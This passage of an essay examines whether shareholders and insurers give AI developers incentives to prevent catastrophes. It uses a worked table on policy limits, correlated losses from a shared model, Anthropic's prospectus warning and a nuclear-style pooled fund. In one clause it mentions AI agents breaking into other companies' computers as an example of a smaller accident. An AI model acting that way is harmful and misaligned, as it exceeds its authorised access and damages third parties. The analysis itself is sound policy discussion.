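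Investors who want to prevent human extinction could still vote for a slowdown, campaign for a law or give money to research. But Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote its founders, and people can campaign for a law without owning shares. Share prices can indirectly support work that reduces the risk of extinction when the same work also prevents smaller accidents, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' computers. They don't support research that is useful only against a disaster nobody would survive.

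### What insurers could do

An insurer has a financial reason to find out how safe its customer is. It might offer a developer lower premiums for using an outside evaluator or monitoring its AI agents, refuse to cover untested models, or exclude some kinds of harm. This could work well for frequent, moderate losses, where insurers can compare premiums with claims as they do for cars.

It works much less well when a loss could exceed the limit of the policy. Suppose that an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion a year, and the developer can adopt either of two safeguards:

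| | Prevents data leaks | Prevents a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if it happens | $100 million | $10 trillion |
| Chance per year, without the safeguard | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance per year, with the safeguard | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected saving to everyone | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Expected saving to the insurer | $5 million | $0.5 million |

The safeguard against catastrophe is worth a thousand times as much to the world as the one that protects customers' files, but the insurer could offer only a tenth of the discount for it. A developer that followed its insurer's advice would therefore protect the files first. Insurers, like buyers, would mainly reward product safety.

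A higher policy limit would help, but insurers don't have $10 trillion, and one that went bankrupt would leave the rest of the claim unpaid. Its owners, like an AI developer's shareholders, can lose only what they have invested. They might be tempted to underprice cover against enormous disasters, because they would collect premiums until a disaster happened and the victims would then bear most of the loss. Regulators require insurers to hold capital partly to prevent this.

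AI also threatens the usual way insurers spread risk. If 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year, and their accidents are independent, their insurer can expect about ten claims and will hardly ever see more than twenty, so it needs about $200 million to be fairly safe. If all the businesses use the same model and a single flaw would hit them all at once, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but it comes from a 1% chance of losing $10 billion, which would ruin an insurer with $200 million.

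Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might not be able to insure itself adequately. According to CBS News, it said that any single insurer, and even the whole industry, might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Capital alone would not make up for a lack of expertise, since an insurer that can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one will charge both developers the same. Better outside evaluation would make insurance a stronger incentive for safety.

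An uninsured developer still has an incentive to be careful, because it bears the whole loss from an accident until its money runs out. A developer with $230 billion in cash can pay for most accidents itself. But without insurance, it has no outside party that shares the loss and can insist on checking its work.

The United States faced a similar shortage of cover for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, reactor owners must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all of them contribute to a common fund up to a legal limit. Each owner therefore has a financial stake in how safely the others run their reactors. A similar scheme for AI would make every developer pay towards a catastrophe caused by any one of them, which would give careful developers a reason to inspect reckless ones. Congress would probably have to impose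 it, because the most reckless developers would gain least by joining. The scheme would do nothing about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim.
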